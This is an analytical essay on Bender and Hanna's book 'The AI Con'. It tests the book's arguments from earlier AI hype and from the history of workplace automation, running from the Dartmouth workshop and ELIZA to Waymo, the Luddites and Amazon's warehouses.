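# Earlier automation hype as precedent in Bender and Hanna's "The AI Con"

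## The book and its argument from earlier hype

*The AI Con* is a 2025 book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argue that companies oversell the technologies they call artificial intelligence (AI), and that this enriches a few firms and investors while harming other people. Much of their argument is historical. They say that promoters have made inflated claims about thinking machines since the 1950s, and that employers have used machines against their workers for much longer. They infer from this record that the public should distrust what promoters say about AI today.

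Bender is a professor at the University of Washington and co-wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, an early warning about the risks of ever larger language models. Hanna worked on Google's Ethical AI team and is now research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit. They met online in 2020 and soon wrote papers with three colleagues on how poorly the AI field evaluates its systems and handles its data.

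The book grew out of a podcast. Bender and Hanna recount in *The AI Con* that in April 2022 they were debating in a group chat how to answer AI hype in the form of scientific papers and long interviews. Margaret Mitchell, a colleague in the chat, suggested imitating *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over terrible science fiction films. A few months later Bender found a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, with an estimated reading time of an hour, and asked for help giving it that treatment. Hanna volunteered. They planned a livestream of about an hour, but it ran to a second and third session, and they kept going. In Hendrix's interview *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), Bender dates the first streams to August 2022 and the podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to the spring of 2023. She explains there that on the podcast they always respond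 to someone else's text, whereas in the book they had to make a case that stood on its own.

Harper published *The AI Con* in the United States on 13 May 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews. Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, and most of the failures they list in the opening chapter date from 2017 to 2023. The next chapters cover thinking machines, work, social services, and art, journalism and science. The last two cover AI "doomers" and "boosters" (people who promote AI as the solution to most problems) and what to do.

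Bender and Hanna's stated primary goal is "to inhibit the next tech bubble", and they expect bubbles to recur. Hughey (2025), in *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears*, quotes the final chapter, where they predict that the present bubble will burst and that, given history, it is unlikely to be the last. They expect the next technologies to have other names, but think the dynamics of hype will probably be the same. They were too early on timing. In May 2025, in Because Language's podcast episode *The A.I. Con*, Hanna saw signs that the boom was nearing its end. Late that year, Mercor, a start-up that finds experts to label data for AI companies, had reached a valuation of $10 billion, as Bender (2026) notes in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*.

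### "AI", automation and hype

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term. They argue that people use it when they stand to profit from the belief that their product resembles a human being. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. Bender and Hanna also point to the last "AI winter", when funding for AI research and interest in it fell. Companies kept selling speech synthesis, machine translation and robotics during that time without calling them AI. They adopted the label in the 2010s, when deep learning, a method of finding patterns in very large collections of data, became practical.

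That is decent evidence that people use the label when it attracts money. But artificial intelligence is also the name of a research field, which has had a regular international conference since 1969, as Bender's own encyclopedia article notes. Bender still thinks it was a marketing term first. John McCarthy coined the phrase in a funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and needed one name for a set of quite different problems.

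In place of "AI" the authors prefer "automation", meaning that a machine does a task people did, and they ask each time which task it is. They sort the products on sale into five kinds:

- decision making, as when a program helps to set bail, approve loans, screen résumés or allocate benefits;
- classification, which covers sorting family photos, matching a security-camera frame to a driver's licence, and grouping web users for advertisers;
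- recommendation, the ordering of a social media feed or a list of films;
- transcription and translation from one format to another, such as speech into text, English into Hebrew, or a selfie into a cartoon;
- generation of text and images, the business of ChatGPT and its competitors.

Sorting the products matters because if people think that one "intelligence" both sharpens their photos and chats with them about any topic, each product makes the other look cleverer, and they may then accept the same supposed intelligence as a judge of who gets social benefits. Once the products are separated, a buyer can ask whether anyone could sensibly get from each one's input to its output. Bender told Hendrix that a recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, even if the transcript has errors, but a photograph of a face does not contain enough to show whether the person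 is a criminal, because "criminal" is a social category, not a facial feature. Bender then wants to know whose labour went into the product, whether anyone tested it under the conditions in which it is used, and what recourse people have if it harms them.

The book defines hype as "the aggrandizement of some person, artifact, technology, or technique" that you must buy or invest in early or else miss out. A boast becomes hype when it comes with a threat of being left behind. In the book's examples, managers are warned that competitors will "eat your lunch", teachers that they will fail to prepare pupils for the workplace, and programmers that they will miss deadlines without the new tools. Bender and Hanna argue that all technology hype exists to sell things, and that AI hype also draws on a popular fantasy of sentient machines, which can be pleasant or frightening.

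Bender and Hanna also count warnings of catastrophe as hype. They open the book at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna regard such figures as fantasy and the talk about them as a ruse that makes AI's builders look powerful and draws attention away from people like Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 after a facial recognition search wrongly matched his licence photo to footage of a theft. The arrest did real harm, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are sincere or correct.

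Bender and Hanna call the hype a "con" rather than just an "exaggeration" because someone gains from it. They describe a few well-placed companies taking other people's creative work, data and labour, and replacing good services with imitations. On the podcast Because Language, Bender described cons stacked on cons. At the bottom is the chatbot that passes for something that understands. Next come the promises of automated tutors and therapists, and then the demand that the public hand over its data and capital, on the grounds that otherwise somebody else (usually China) will build the bad AI.

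Bender and Hanna use the word "con" loosely, since it normally implies a deliberate lie. They allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, and in 'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst' (2025), an excerpt from the book, they also find "true believers" among the investors. What matters to them is that the pitch works. On that reading, "con" describes who profits from a false impression, and they do not need to prove that anyone set out to deceive.

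### What a language model does

The false impression that most concerns Bender and Hanna comes from the large language model, the program at the core of a chatbot. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, from which it builds a statistical model of which words tend to occur where. Given a prompt, it calculates what word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. eCampusOntario's textbook section *How do ChatBots Synthesize Sentences?* traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1948 and Andrey Markov in 1913. Engineers long used such models to decide which of two strings of words was more plausible. Bender says in a set of lecture slides that generative AI turns those systems inside out, so that the question becomes "What word comes next?" Companies then adjust the model further, using people's ratings of its answers.

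Bender and Hanna call a chatbot a "synthetic text extruding machine", meaning that its output is manufactured material pressed into the shape of language. They deny that there is any understanding behind the text, or any intention to tell the reader something. Bender also likens it to papier-mâché made from the training data. In *Beyond the Hype*, a short summary of the book, Bender and Hanna write that people understand language partly by using what they know or guess about the speaker to work out what that person meant. Because people do this by reflex, they argue, readers of a chatbot's text imagine a speaker who isn't there, and so the text seems to have understanding behind it.

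The assertion fairly describes how the words are produced, but the denial needs a further argument, since "a likely next word" doesn't specify how much work goes into finding it. The likely next line of a half-finished computer program depends on what the program is for, and a system that keeps getting such lines right must be tracking something about that purpose, whether or not one calls it understanding. One also can't tell from the name what the output is good for. Hedvig Skirgård, one of the hosts of Because Language, told Bender and Hanna that she gives a chatbot faulty code, applies the repair it suggests and checks whether the result is reasonable. Bender approved of keeping to specific uses where the user can verify the answer, but she was nervous about Skirgård's other habit of asking for citations.

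Despite its title, "The AI Con" accepts that some applications of machine learning are well scoped and well tested, rest on suitable training data, and deserve their place among everyday tools. Its examples are spell-checkers, which can now flag a real word in the wrong place, and image processing that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look. In conversation, Bender adds autocorrect, transcription and machine translation, provided the makers are open about how accurate they are. A modern spell-checker and a chatbot can both draw on statistics about which words go together, so Bender and Hanna object less to the mathematics than to the size of the promises made about it. Hanna gives a financial reason for those promises, which is that a better autocorrect cannot justify an industry that needs something like $600 billion in revenue.

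### Two histories, two arguments

Bender and Hanna make two arguments from precedent, one about promoters and one about employers. The two often appear on the same page and are easy to mistake for a single argument.

Bender and Hanna trace promoters' exaggeration back to the founders of the field. "As long as there's been research on AI, there's been AI hype," they write, describing researchers who won Cold War military funding with huge claims, little evidence and changing standards for success. They say today's boosters have the same habits, but pursue market valuations as well as defence contracts. The sums have grown. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in the second quarter of 2024 AI and machine learning companies received $27.1 billion, nearly half of all venture capital for the quarter. People with that much at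 stake have a motive to exaggerate, and their predecessors did exaggerate, so outsiders should not take their word.

This advice is hard to fault. It gives a reason to ask for a test of a product but doesn't show whether the product would pass, since companies have the same motive to praise their products whether or not they work. Bender and Hanna sometimes go further than the advice. "I would say historically, it's always been a con," Bender told Because Language, and Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* quotes a line from the book that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality". Those are claims about the technology, and supporting them requires looking at what the technology does.

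Hanna summarised the book's argument about employers when she told Hendrix that workers will not lose their jobs to AI, but the jobs will get "shittier". The worry is deskilling, which means reorganising work so that it needs less skill and employers can pay less for it. ZNetwork's review of *The AI Con* treats the whole book as an account of how employers use AI to intensify and degrade work, from Amazon's warehouses to newsrooms. The precedents for this argument predate computing and go back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s in disputes over wages and control. As a speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion argued, for two hundred years the question has been less how powerful a technology is than what management can do with it, such as justify layoffs or sell worse goods so cheaply that competitors go under.

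Two of Bender and Hanna's cases show that the pressure on pay depends little on the quality of the machine. Hollywood's screenwriters, who struck for 148 days in 2023, feared that studios would have a chatbot produce a script and then pay a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate, which is much lower than the rate for an original. This would save a studio money even if the chatbot's script were bad. Translators faced much the same pressure from a better tool. Bender lists machine translation among useful technologies, but Bender's encyclopedia article reports that translators' work dwindled after ChatGPT arrived and was partly replaced by offers to correct machine output. Correcting pays less and is not correspondingly easier.

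It follows that even if AI did everything its sellers promise, which would refute the strand of the argument about promoters, employers could still use it to cut wages. They might find it easier, since the threat to replace someone is more convincing when the machine can do the work. A product can also be oversold without harming workers. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model that it promoted as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems. Scientists shared examples of its fabrications, and the public demonstration lasted only three days, which left little time for anyone to lose a job to it. Hanna also told Hendrix that several unions, including the screenwriters', have contract terms on generative AI. Where such terms hold, a firm may buy an overhyped product and still be unable to use it against its staff.

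Each strand therefore has to be tested against different evidence. Testing the one about promoters means comparing what they promised with what their systems later did, while testing the one about employers requires evidence on wages, staffing, and who controls the pace of work.

Hanna's slogan is that AI will not take your job but will make it worse. The prediction that jobs will get worse is about employers, and it can hold even if the technology improves a great deal. But whether AI will take your job depends partly on what machines can do. In their summary of the book, Bender and Hanna support their view that it won't by saying that text and image generators cannot adequately do the work of designers or journalists, only do it "well enough for careers to be cut short". If the generators become adequate, that half of the slogan loses its support, and the workers it was meant to reassure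 are worse off than Bender and Hanna told them.

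## Promises of thinking machines, from the 1950s to driverless cars

Bender and Hanna begin their history of AI promoters at Dartmouth College, where a group of mathematicians, physicists and engineers met in the summer of 1956 to discuss "thinking machines". According to Bender and Hanna, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Frank Rosenblatt wanted to build tools for administrative and ultimately military systems. They say the four men played up the Soviet threat to win defence funding, then argued that human beings were simple enough for computers to match. They also accuse the men of making huge claims, changing what counted as success and citing other work badly.

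### Dartmouth and its sponsors

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proposed that ten men study artificial intelligence for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of the proposal's problems in a summer.

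That is a huge claim with little behind it, much as the book says, but the proposers admitted that nobody had precisely formulated their idea about language or worked out examples of it, and they called their idea about creativity "clearly incomplete". (Bender and Hanna take the language topic to be what we now call programming languages, but it is about human thought, which the proposers speculated consists largely of manipulating words.) Their view of hardware looks worse today. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and small, but thought the bigger obstacle was that people couldn't write programs to make full use of them. Bender and Hanna credit the success of deep learning in the 2010s mostly to cheap microchips and the mass of data on the web, neither of which researchers had in 1955.

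The proposal does not appeal to national defence or the Soviet threat, and the grant was civilian. According to *Animo nullius*, Penn's (2023) history of the field's origins, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 of the $13,500 requested. Robert Morison, who approved the grant, evidently did not take the pitch at face value. He called it a "modest gamble" and urged the organisers to invite psychologists, if only to stop the group speculating too wildly about the brain, but none took part.

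In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that some of the people invited never came, most of the others stayed briefly, and "there was no real joint work". Only two projects had results from actual programs: the Logic Theory Machine, which Simon, Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw used to prove theorems in logic, and a program that learned to play checkers. "Minsky and I had theories," McCarthy wrote. He also explained why he chose the name "artificial intelligence". Shannon had insisted on a modest title for an earlier collection of papers, many of which McCarthy found pedestrian, and this time McCarthy wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". That supports the book's view that he picked the label for effect.

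The military explanation fits the founders' careers better than it fits their workshop. Newell and Simon worked together at the RAND Corporation, which served the Air Force. The Navy funded the laboratory where Rosenblatt built early neural networks. Minsky acknowledged support from the Army, Navy and Air Force in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he submitted in 1960. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

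Haigh nevertheless doubts that the money explains much about AI. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of all federal research funding in the 1950s, so almost any expensive field would show the same pattern. AI's share was also small beside projects such as air defence. Haigh sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Cold War's money to their own obsessions. ARPA gave grants to well-connected groups without competitive review or fixed deliverables, so these groups' connections may have mattered more than their claims. Haigh agrees, however, that the field depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near.

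Penn takes the Cold War more seriously. He places the Rockefeller Foundation within an establishment that wanted American leadership against the Soviet Union, so even its $7,500 grant would have been partly geopolitical. But he gives at least as much weight to IBM's commercial ambitions, and says historians have yet to separate commercial from military influence after 1960. "Cold War money" fairly describes the conditions in which the field developed, but it is a weaker explanation of why its founders exaggerated.

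The book's best evidence of exaggeration comes from Penn. His thesis, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), studies the same four men whom Bender and Hanna name, and in a later article he accuses them of "speculative rhetoric, fluid definitions of key terms and poor citation practices". Minsky, for example, put quotation marks around machine "learning" in the early 1950s but had dropped them by the end of the decade. Older colleagues, including Shannon and John von Neumann, objected to this sort of language at the time.

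In 1956 Minsky wrote that human beings are "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". Bender and Hanna take this as an argument that people aren't all that complex, which is an odd reading, since he called the machines "very complicated". The idea that people are machines is much older than the Cold War, and McCarthy traces it to the French Enlightenment. It becomes a sales pitch when somebody adds a date for building such a machine, but one can believe it and still think that nobody will build a machine comparable to a person for centuries.

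### ELIZA and its author

Joseph Weizenbaum, a German émigré who taught at MIT, is the hero of the book's short history. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, which many people call the first chatbot. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout in his archives and running the program again on an emulated IBM computer of the period.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's method, which is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a user types "Lately I am nervous about flying" and the program, looking up each word in a dictionary of keywords, finds "am". That keyword has a template, (0 I AM 0), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The template cuts the sentence into four pieces: "lately", "I", "am" and "nervous about flying". A matching rule, (HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN 4), then adds the fourth piece to a stock phrase, and the program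 prints "How long have you been nervous about flying". The rule would also work on "I am splunge about flying", because it doesn't use the meaning of the fourth piece. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back, because such a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient then credits the therapist with knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum pointed out that these assumptions are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Bender and Hanna similarly say that ChatGPT's readers imagine a mind behind the text.

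ELIZA is good evidence that people see understanding in programs that have none. It can't show that a later program also lacks understanding, because Weizenbaum proved that ELIZA understood nothing by printing its rules, and nobody can do that for a large language model. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argued that language models resemble ELIZA because they get lost when a conversation changes direction or refers back to something earlier, but this is no longer true of them.

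In the book's account, Weizenbaum became a critic because he was shocked by how people responded to ELIZA. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists the responses: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automating therapy, and others believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum later wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation*, that even short exposures to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

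Weizenbaum's shock was probably real, but his distrust predated it. Shrager found it in his first paper, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", a two-page piece from 1962 about a program that played the board game gomoku. Weizenbaum wrote there that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". He proposed measuring success as the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they stay fooled. Shrager concludes that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and never meant it as a chatbot. The 1966 paper partly supports this, since it describes planned experiments on what makes users believe they are typing to a person. But Weizenbaum also hoped that ELIZA would eventually build up a picture of its user's beliefs and detect contradictions in them, which sounds more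 like a research programme than a warning. ARPA partly funded the work, as it did that of the people he later criticised.

In 1976 Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described it as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. According to University of St Andrews slides, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum did not attack the possibility of AI, only its use in some situations.

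Bender and Hanna repeat Weizenbaum's warning about the illusion that computers understand, and they share his view that some work should stay with people. But they usually add that machines can't do this work. Weizenbaum's moral argument doesn't depend on that claim, so he could still object to using a program that became an excellent judge or therapist. Such a program would undermine much of Bender and Hanna's case against hype.

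### A forecast with a date on it

Bender and Hanna's brief history names Simon but leaves out his best-known promise. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" within the same ten years. The omission is strange, because testing the argument from precedent requires specific claims like these, made by founders of the field with a deadline of 1968.

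Both forecasts failed. No computer came near the chess title in 1968, and IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, 29 years late. The theorem is harder to date because it depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s but was little known outside the field. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is important by any standard. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose language lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By this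 stricter standard, the theorem came 58 years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

They were badly wrong about the date, but the goals turned out to be possible. They also wrongly expected programs to reason roughly as people do. Modern chess programs use methods unlike anything that plausibly happens in a human mind, as Haigh notes in *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM. A sponsor who had planned for 1968 would have wasted the money, but a critic who concluded from the missed date that computers would never do these things would also have been wrong.

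If every missed deadline counts as merely "late", no forecast can ever fail, and promoters could go on collecting money indefinitely. The date is part of the promise, and it was often what persuaded people to pay. In 1960 Simon declared that "much less than 25 years" would bring machines technically capable of replacing people in every function in an organisation. That deadline passed in 1985 and the promise is still unmet. The success of the chess forecast is no reason to treat this one as nearly fulfilled.

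Not everyone expected quick results. In 1950 Alan Turing thought it would take another fifty years of progress before educated people accepted the idea of a thinking machine. Leaving out forecasts like this makes the field look more uniformly reckless than it was.

Critics and the wider public have also moved the goalposts for machine intelligence. Chess was once a standard example of what a thinking machine would have to master. Programs on smartphones now beat grandmasters, but Haigh observes that, rather than call computers our intellectual superiors, "we have collectively agreed that intelligence is not needed to play chess". That may well be right, but anyone who decided it only after machines had won cannot fairly complain when promoters revise their own tests.

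### The winter and the auction

An "AI winter", or slump in the field, followed the promises. Popular histories often count two, the first in the 1970s, but Haigh presents evidence against that earlier one in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the AI group in the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh dates the real slump from the late 1980s and thinks it lasted about two decades.

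It followed a boom in expert systems, which apply rules that engineers draw from interviews with human specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, describes events that match the book's playbook more closely than anything at Dartmouth does. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, campaigned for massive public investment by warning that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing. Funding followed, including a new programme at DARPA, formerly ARPA, which promised Congress direct military applications. The computer maker DEC boasted that two expert systems saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, which few companies could afford.

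DARPA had picked self-driving vehicles as a test case. In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", start-ups collapse and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, but the work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became an important foundation for later driverless cars.

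The slump also hurt research on neural networks, which learn patterns from examples by adjusting the connections between simulated neurons. They had already dropped out of mainstream computer science. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dealt with attempts to build such systems in two sentences, because "none of them have met with any degree of success". Rich was an expert arguing from precedent about a technique with a long record of disappointment, and she was mistaken. Deep learning descends from that technique. The people who kept working on it mostly used other names for it, such as pattern recognition.

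In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, secretly auctioned their company during a research conference near Lake Tahoe. It had no product, and its website showed only its name. Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu bid, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and sold to Google. Bender and Hanna present the auction as the start of an era powered by money and hype. Attendance at the conference, NeurIPS, rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019. The auction shows how quickly money arrived, but it is poor evidence that the buyers had been fooled, because the company had a paper showing that its method worked. Dartmouth's organisers had no such paper in 1955.

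### Driverless cars

The driverless car is the easiest to check of the promises that Bender and Hanna mock, because people can look for one on the street. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from the book's first chapter, they write that self-driving cars are "perpetually just around the corner", and add that this means the cars are about to run into you.

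Both of Bender and Hanna's cases involve Tesla. In one, a Tesla employee died when his Model 3 ran off the road after he engaged its "Full Self-Driving" mode. In the other, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced on Thanksgiving Day 2022 that the mode was available, and hours later a car using it was involved in an eight-car pileup on the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. The product's name overstates what it does, since Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road. Musk also promised in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. The phrase "perpetually just around the corner" was about right for Tesla until June 2025, when it began its first paid robotaxi rides in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car.

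When Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was already selling rides in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. The book's description of driverless cars as forever about to arrive was therefore out of date for Waymo. By November 2026 the company was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. People still play a part in the service, because the cars can request advice from remote staff when they are stuck.

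The joke about being run over is also weak as an argument. If Waymo's figure is even roughly right, replacing its cars with human drivers on the same streets would injure more people. The two Tesla crashes did real harm and show what can happen when a company oversells a system that needs supervision. They can't show how dangerous driverless cars are in general, because calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven.

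Bender and Hanna advise separating the products sold under one label, and their argument would have been stronger if they had done this for "self-driving cars". They count Tesla's failures against Waymo, much as a salesman might count Waymo's record in Tesla's favour.

Waymo's conditions of use are still limited. On 11 November 2026, Fortune reports, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026). Its city service kept running, but driverless freeway rides were again a future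 prospect.

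## Automation and work, from the Luddites to Amazon's warehouses

Bender and Hanna also argue from history that employers bring in machines mainly to make labour cheaper and easier to control. They therefore expect AI to make far more jobs worse than it eliminates. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes* page, they write that executives present AI as labour-saving when its real purpose is "labor-breaking". The remote staff who advise stuck robotaxis fit this argument.

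Bender and Hanna's precedents include the Luddites, American car workers and miners in the 1950s, Amazon's warehouses, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. These cases support the claim about employers' motives better than they support the forecast. Machines made some of these jobs worse, but they also eliminated a great many.

### The Luddites

Bender and Hanna describe English weavers who had spent years learning their craft when "power looms, namely water frames" threatened to displace them. They say these "wide frames" could cut the number of workers needed by 75 percent, which meant hundreds of thousands of lost jobs. This account confuses three machines, since a power loom weaves cloth, a water frame spins yarn and a wide frame knits. The weavers are also an odd precedent for the slogan that AI will not take your job, because by the book's own figures the machines took most of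 the jobs.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, describes the wide frame more carefully in a podcast interview, Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026). A skilled knitter made a stocking in one piece. With a wide frame, a less skilled worker could quickly knit pieces of cloth and stitch them into a stocking, but the seam soon came apart. Employers used the frame, which was no great technical advance, to get around laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for the cloth, and they told Parliament that times had changed.

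Luddite machine-breaking began in 1811 among the stocking makers of Nottinghamshire, who wanted employers to stop selling "cut-ups" (stockings sewn from pieces cut out of wide knitted cloth), stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and pay the customary rates. They often spared the knitting frames of employers who complied. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot".

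That supports the book's view of the Luddites as a working-class resistance movement that did not oppose technology as such, as Kevin Crane summarises it in a review for Counterfire. But this view fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked shearing frames. They objected to the machine itself, with good reason, because it did the same job with far fewer people.

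Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) cites the death sentences as evidence of an alliance between business owners and the state. Parliament also repealed the old apprenticeship rules in 1814.

Economic historians have found that workers gained from mechanisation, but only after decades. Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Historians still dispute the early wage figures, but if Allen is right, a knitter aged twenty in 1811 was nearly fifty before wages began to catch up with output.

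### "Automation" in the car plants and the mines

According to Crane, the book also cites major battles that American car workers and miners fought in the 1950s over exploitation through automation. The word "automation" was fairly new then. Delmar Harder, a vice president at Ford, used it in the 1940s for equipment that moved parts from one machine to the next without a worker handling them, and Ford set up an automation department in 1947.

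In *Labor's End*, the historian Jason Resnikoff (2022) argues that the word "automation" soon came to imply that progress would inevitably abolish manual labour, which hid the fact that employers were making people work harder. In a later essay in New Labor Forum, *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, he writes that Ford used the word to pass off a policy of fighting unions and worsening conditions as the natural development of industry.

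Meatpacking companies said they were automating when they brought in power tools. The packinghouse workers' union accepted this in exchange for somewhat better retirement benefits and the right to transfer between jobs. The work sped up, the companies laid people off, and the union advised the laid-off workers to retrain. The union's president later said that the training had left people "unemployed at a higher level of skill". Meatpacking still needs a lot of human labour, but much of it is now non-union.

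Office work fits Hanna's slogan most closely. From the 1950s, employers bought computers to cut clerical costs, and replaced skilled secretaries with large numbers of badly paid women who punched data into cards. According to Resnikoff, the number of clerical workers rose, while the work became faster and more monotonous.

Union leaders found it hard to object to automation when everyone called it progress. At a 1957 meeting of officials from ten of the largest American unions, Sylvia Gottlieb of the Communications Workers warned against becoming known as "weepers" on the subject. The car workers' union had already given up its claim to a say over machines and the pace of work when it signed a 1950 contract with General Motors known as the Treaty of Detroit. Resnikoff calls this a retreat, and the union did give ground on control of the shop floor. But the contract also brought regular raises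 and pensions, which are hard to reconcile with the view that automation simply degrades labour.

Coal fits that story even less well. In the late 1940s mine owners introduced the continuous miner, a machine that tore coal from the face and loaded it in one operation, replacing the separate crews that had cut, drilled, blasted and shovelled. The United Mine Workers accepted it in return for higher wages and a welfare fund, which the owners financed with a payment on every ton of coal. The miners who stayed were well paid, although the machine produced more of the dust that causes black lung. But the machine also took jobs, and employment in American soft-coal mines fell by more than half, from about 416,000 in 1950 to about 169,000 in 1960.

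### Amazon's warehouses and the writers' strike

Amazon is the book's main example of machines setting the pace of work today. In a passage ZNetwork quotes, Bender and Hanna write that warehouse robots set a pace that people cannot sustain, that the strain has injured workers, and that federal safety inspectors have investigated several deaths. Amazon's drivers work gruelling schedules under "AI-enabled" cameras. ZNetwork's review places these practices in the tradition of Frederick Taylor, who broke jobs down into separate tasks in the early 1900s, and of Henry Ford's car factories.

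The review also describes a newer system at Amazon's delivery stations. Pickers used to take packages off a belt and put them in racks for each neighbourhood, and stowers then bagged them for particular city blocks. The new system replaces the pickers and sends the stowers a constant stream of packages. If the stowers fall behind, packages flood the aisles and alarms go off. Most workers now wear headphones because of the noise, and some deliberately work slower than the machines require.

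Deaths and injuries also occur in warehouses without robots, so the useful evidence is a comparison of warehouses with and without them. In 2020 the investigative outlet Reveal compared the two using Amazon's internal records for 2016 to 2019 and found that the rate of serious injuries was about 50 percent higher in the warehouses with robots, which is good support for the book.

The robots may also have removed jobs. ZNetwork cites Benjamin Fong's finding that employment fell by 25 percent at the fulfilment centres where Amazon invested most in automation, while it grew by 20 percent at delivery stations between 2022 and 2024. Amazon hired heavily during the pandemic, so robots may not explain the whole fall. Still, "worse, not fewer" looks only half right for Amazon, the example Bender and Hanna chose.

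The writers' strike is Bender and Hanna's example of workers winning. It ended after 148 days with a contract under which AI cannot count as an author and studios cannot force writers to use it. Actors, on strike at the same time, had faced a proposal to scan performers once and reuse their likenesses forever. Their contract now requires consent and payment for digital replicas. Resnikoff is less impressed, because the writers had set out to reject language models altogether and settled for protection of their credits and pay. The writers still won enforceable rules about how an employer may use a machine, which is roughly what the stocking makers had sought without success.

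### Hidden labour

Bender and Hanna add that jobs that seem to have gone to machines have often gone to lower-paid workers elsewhere. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they write that executives who threaten to replace someone with AI are really threatening to use "stolen data and the labour of over-worked, traumatised workers".

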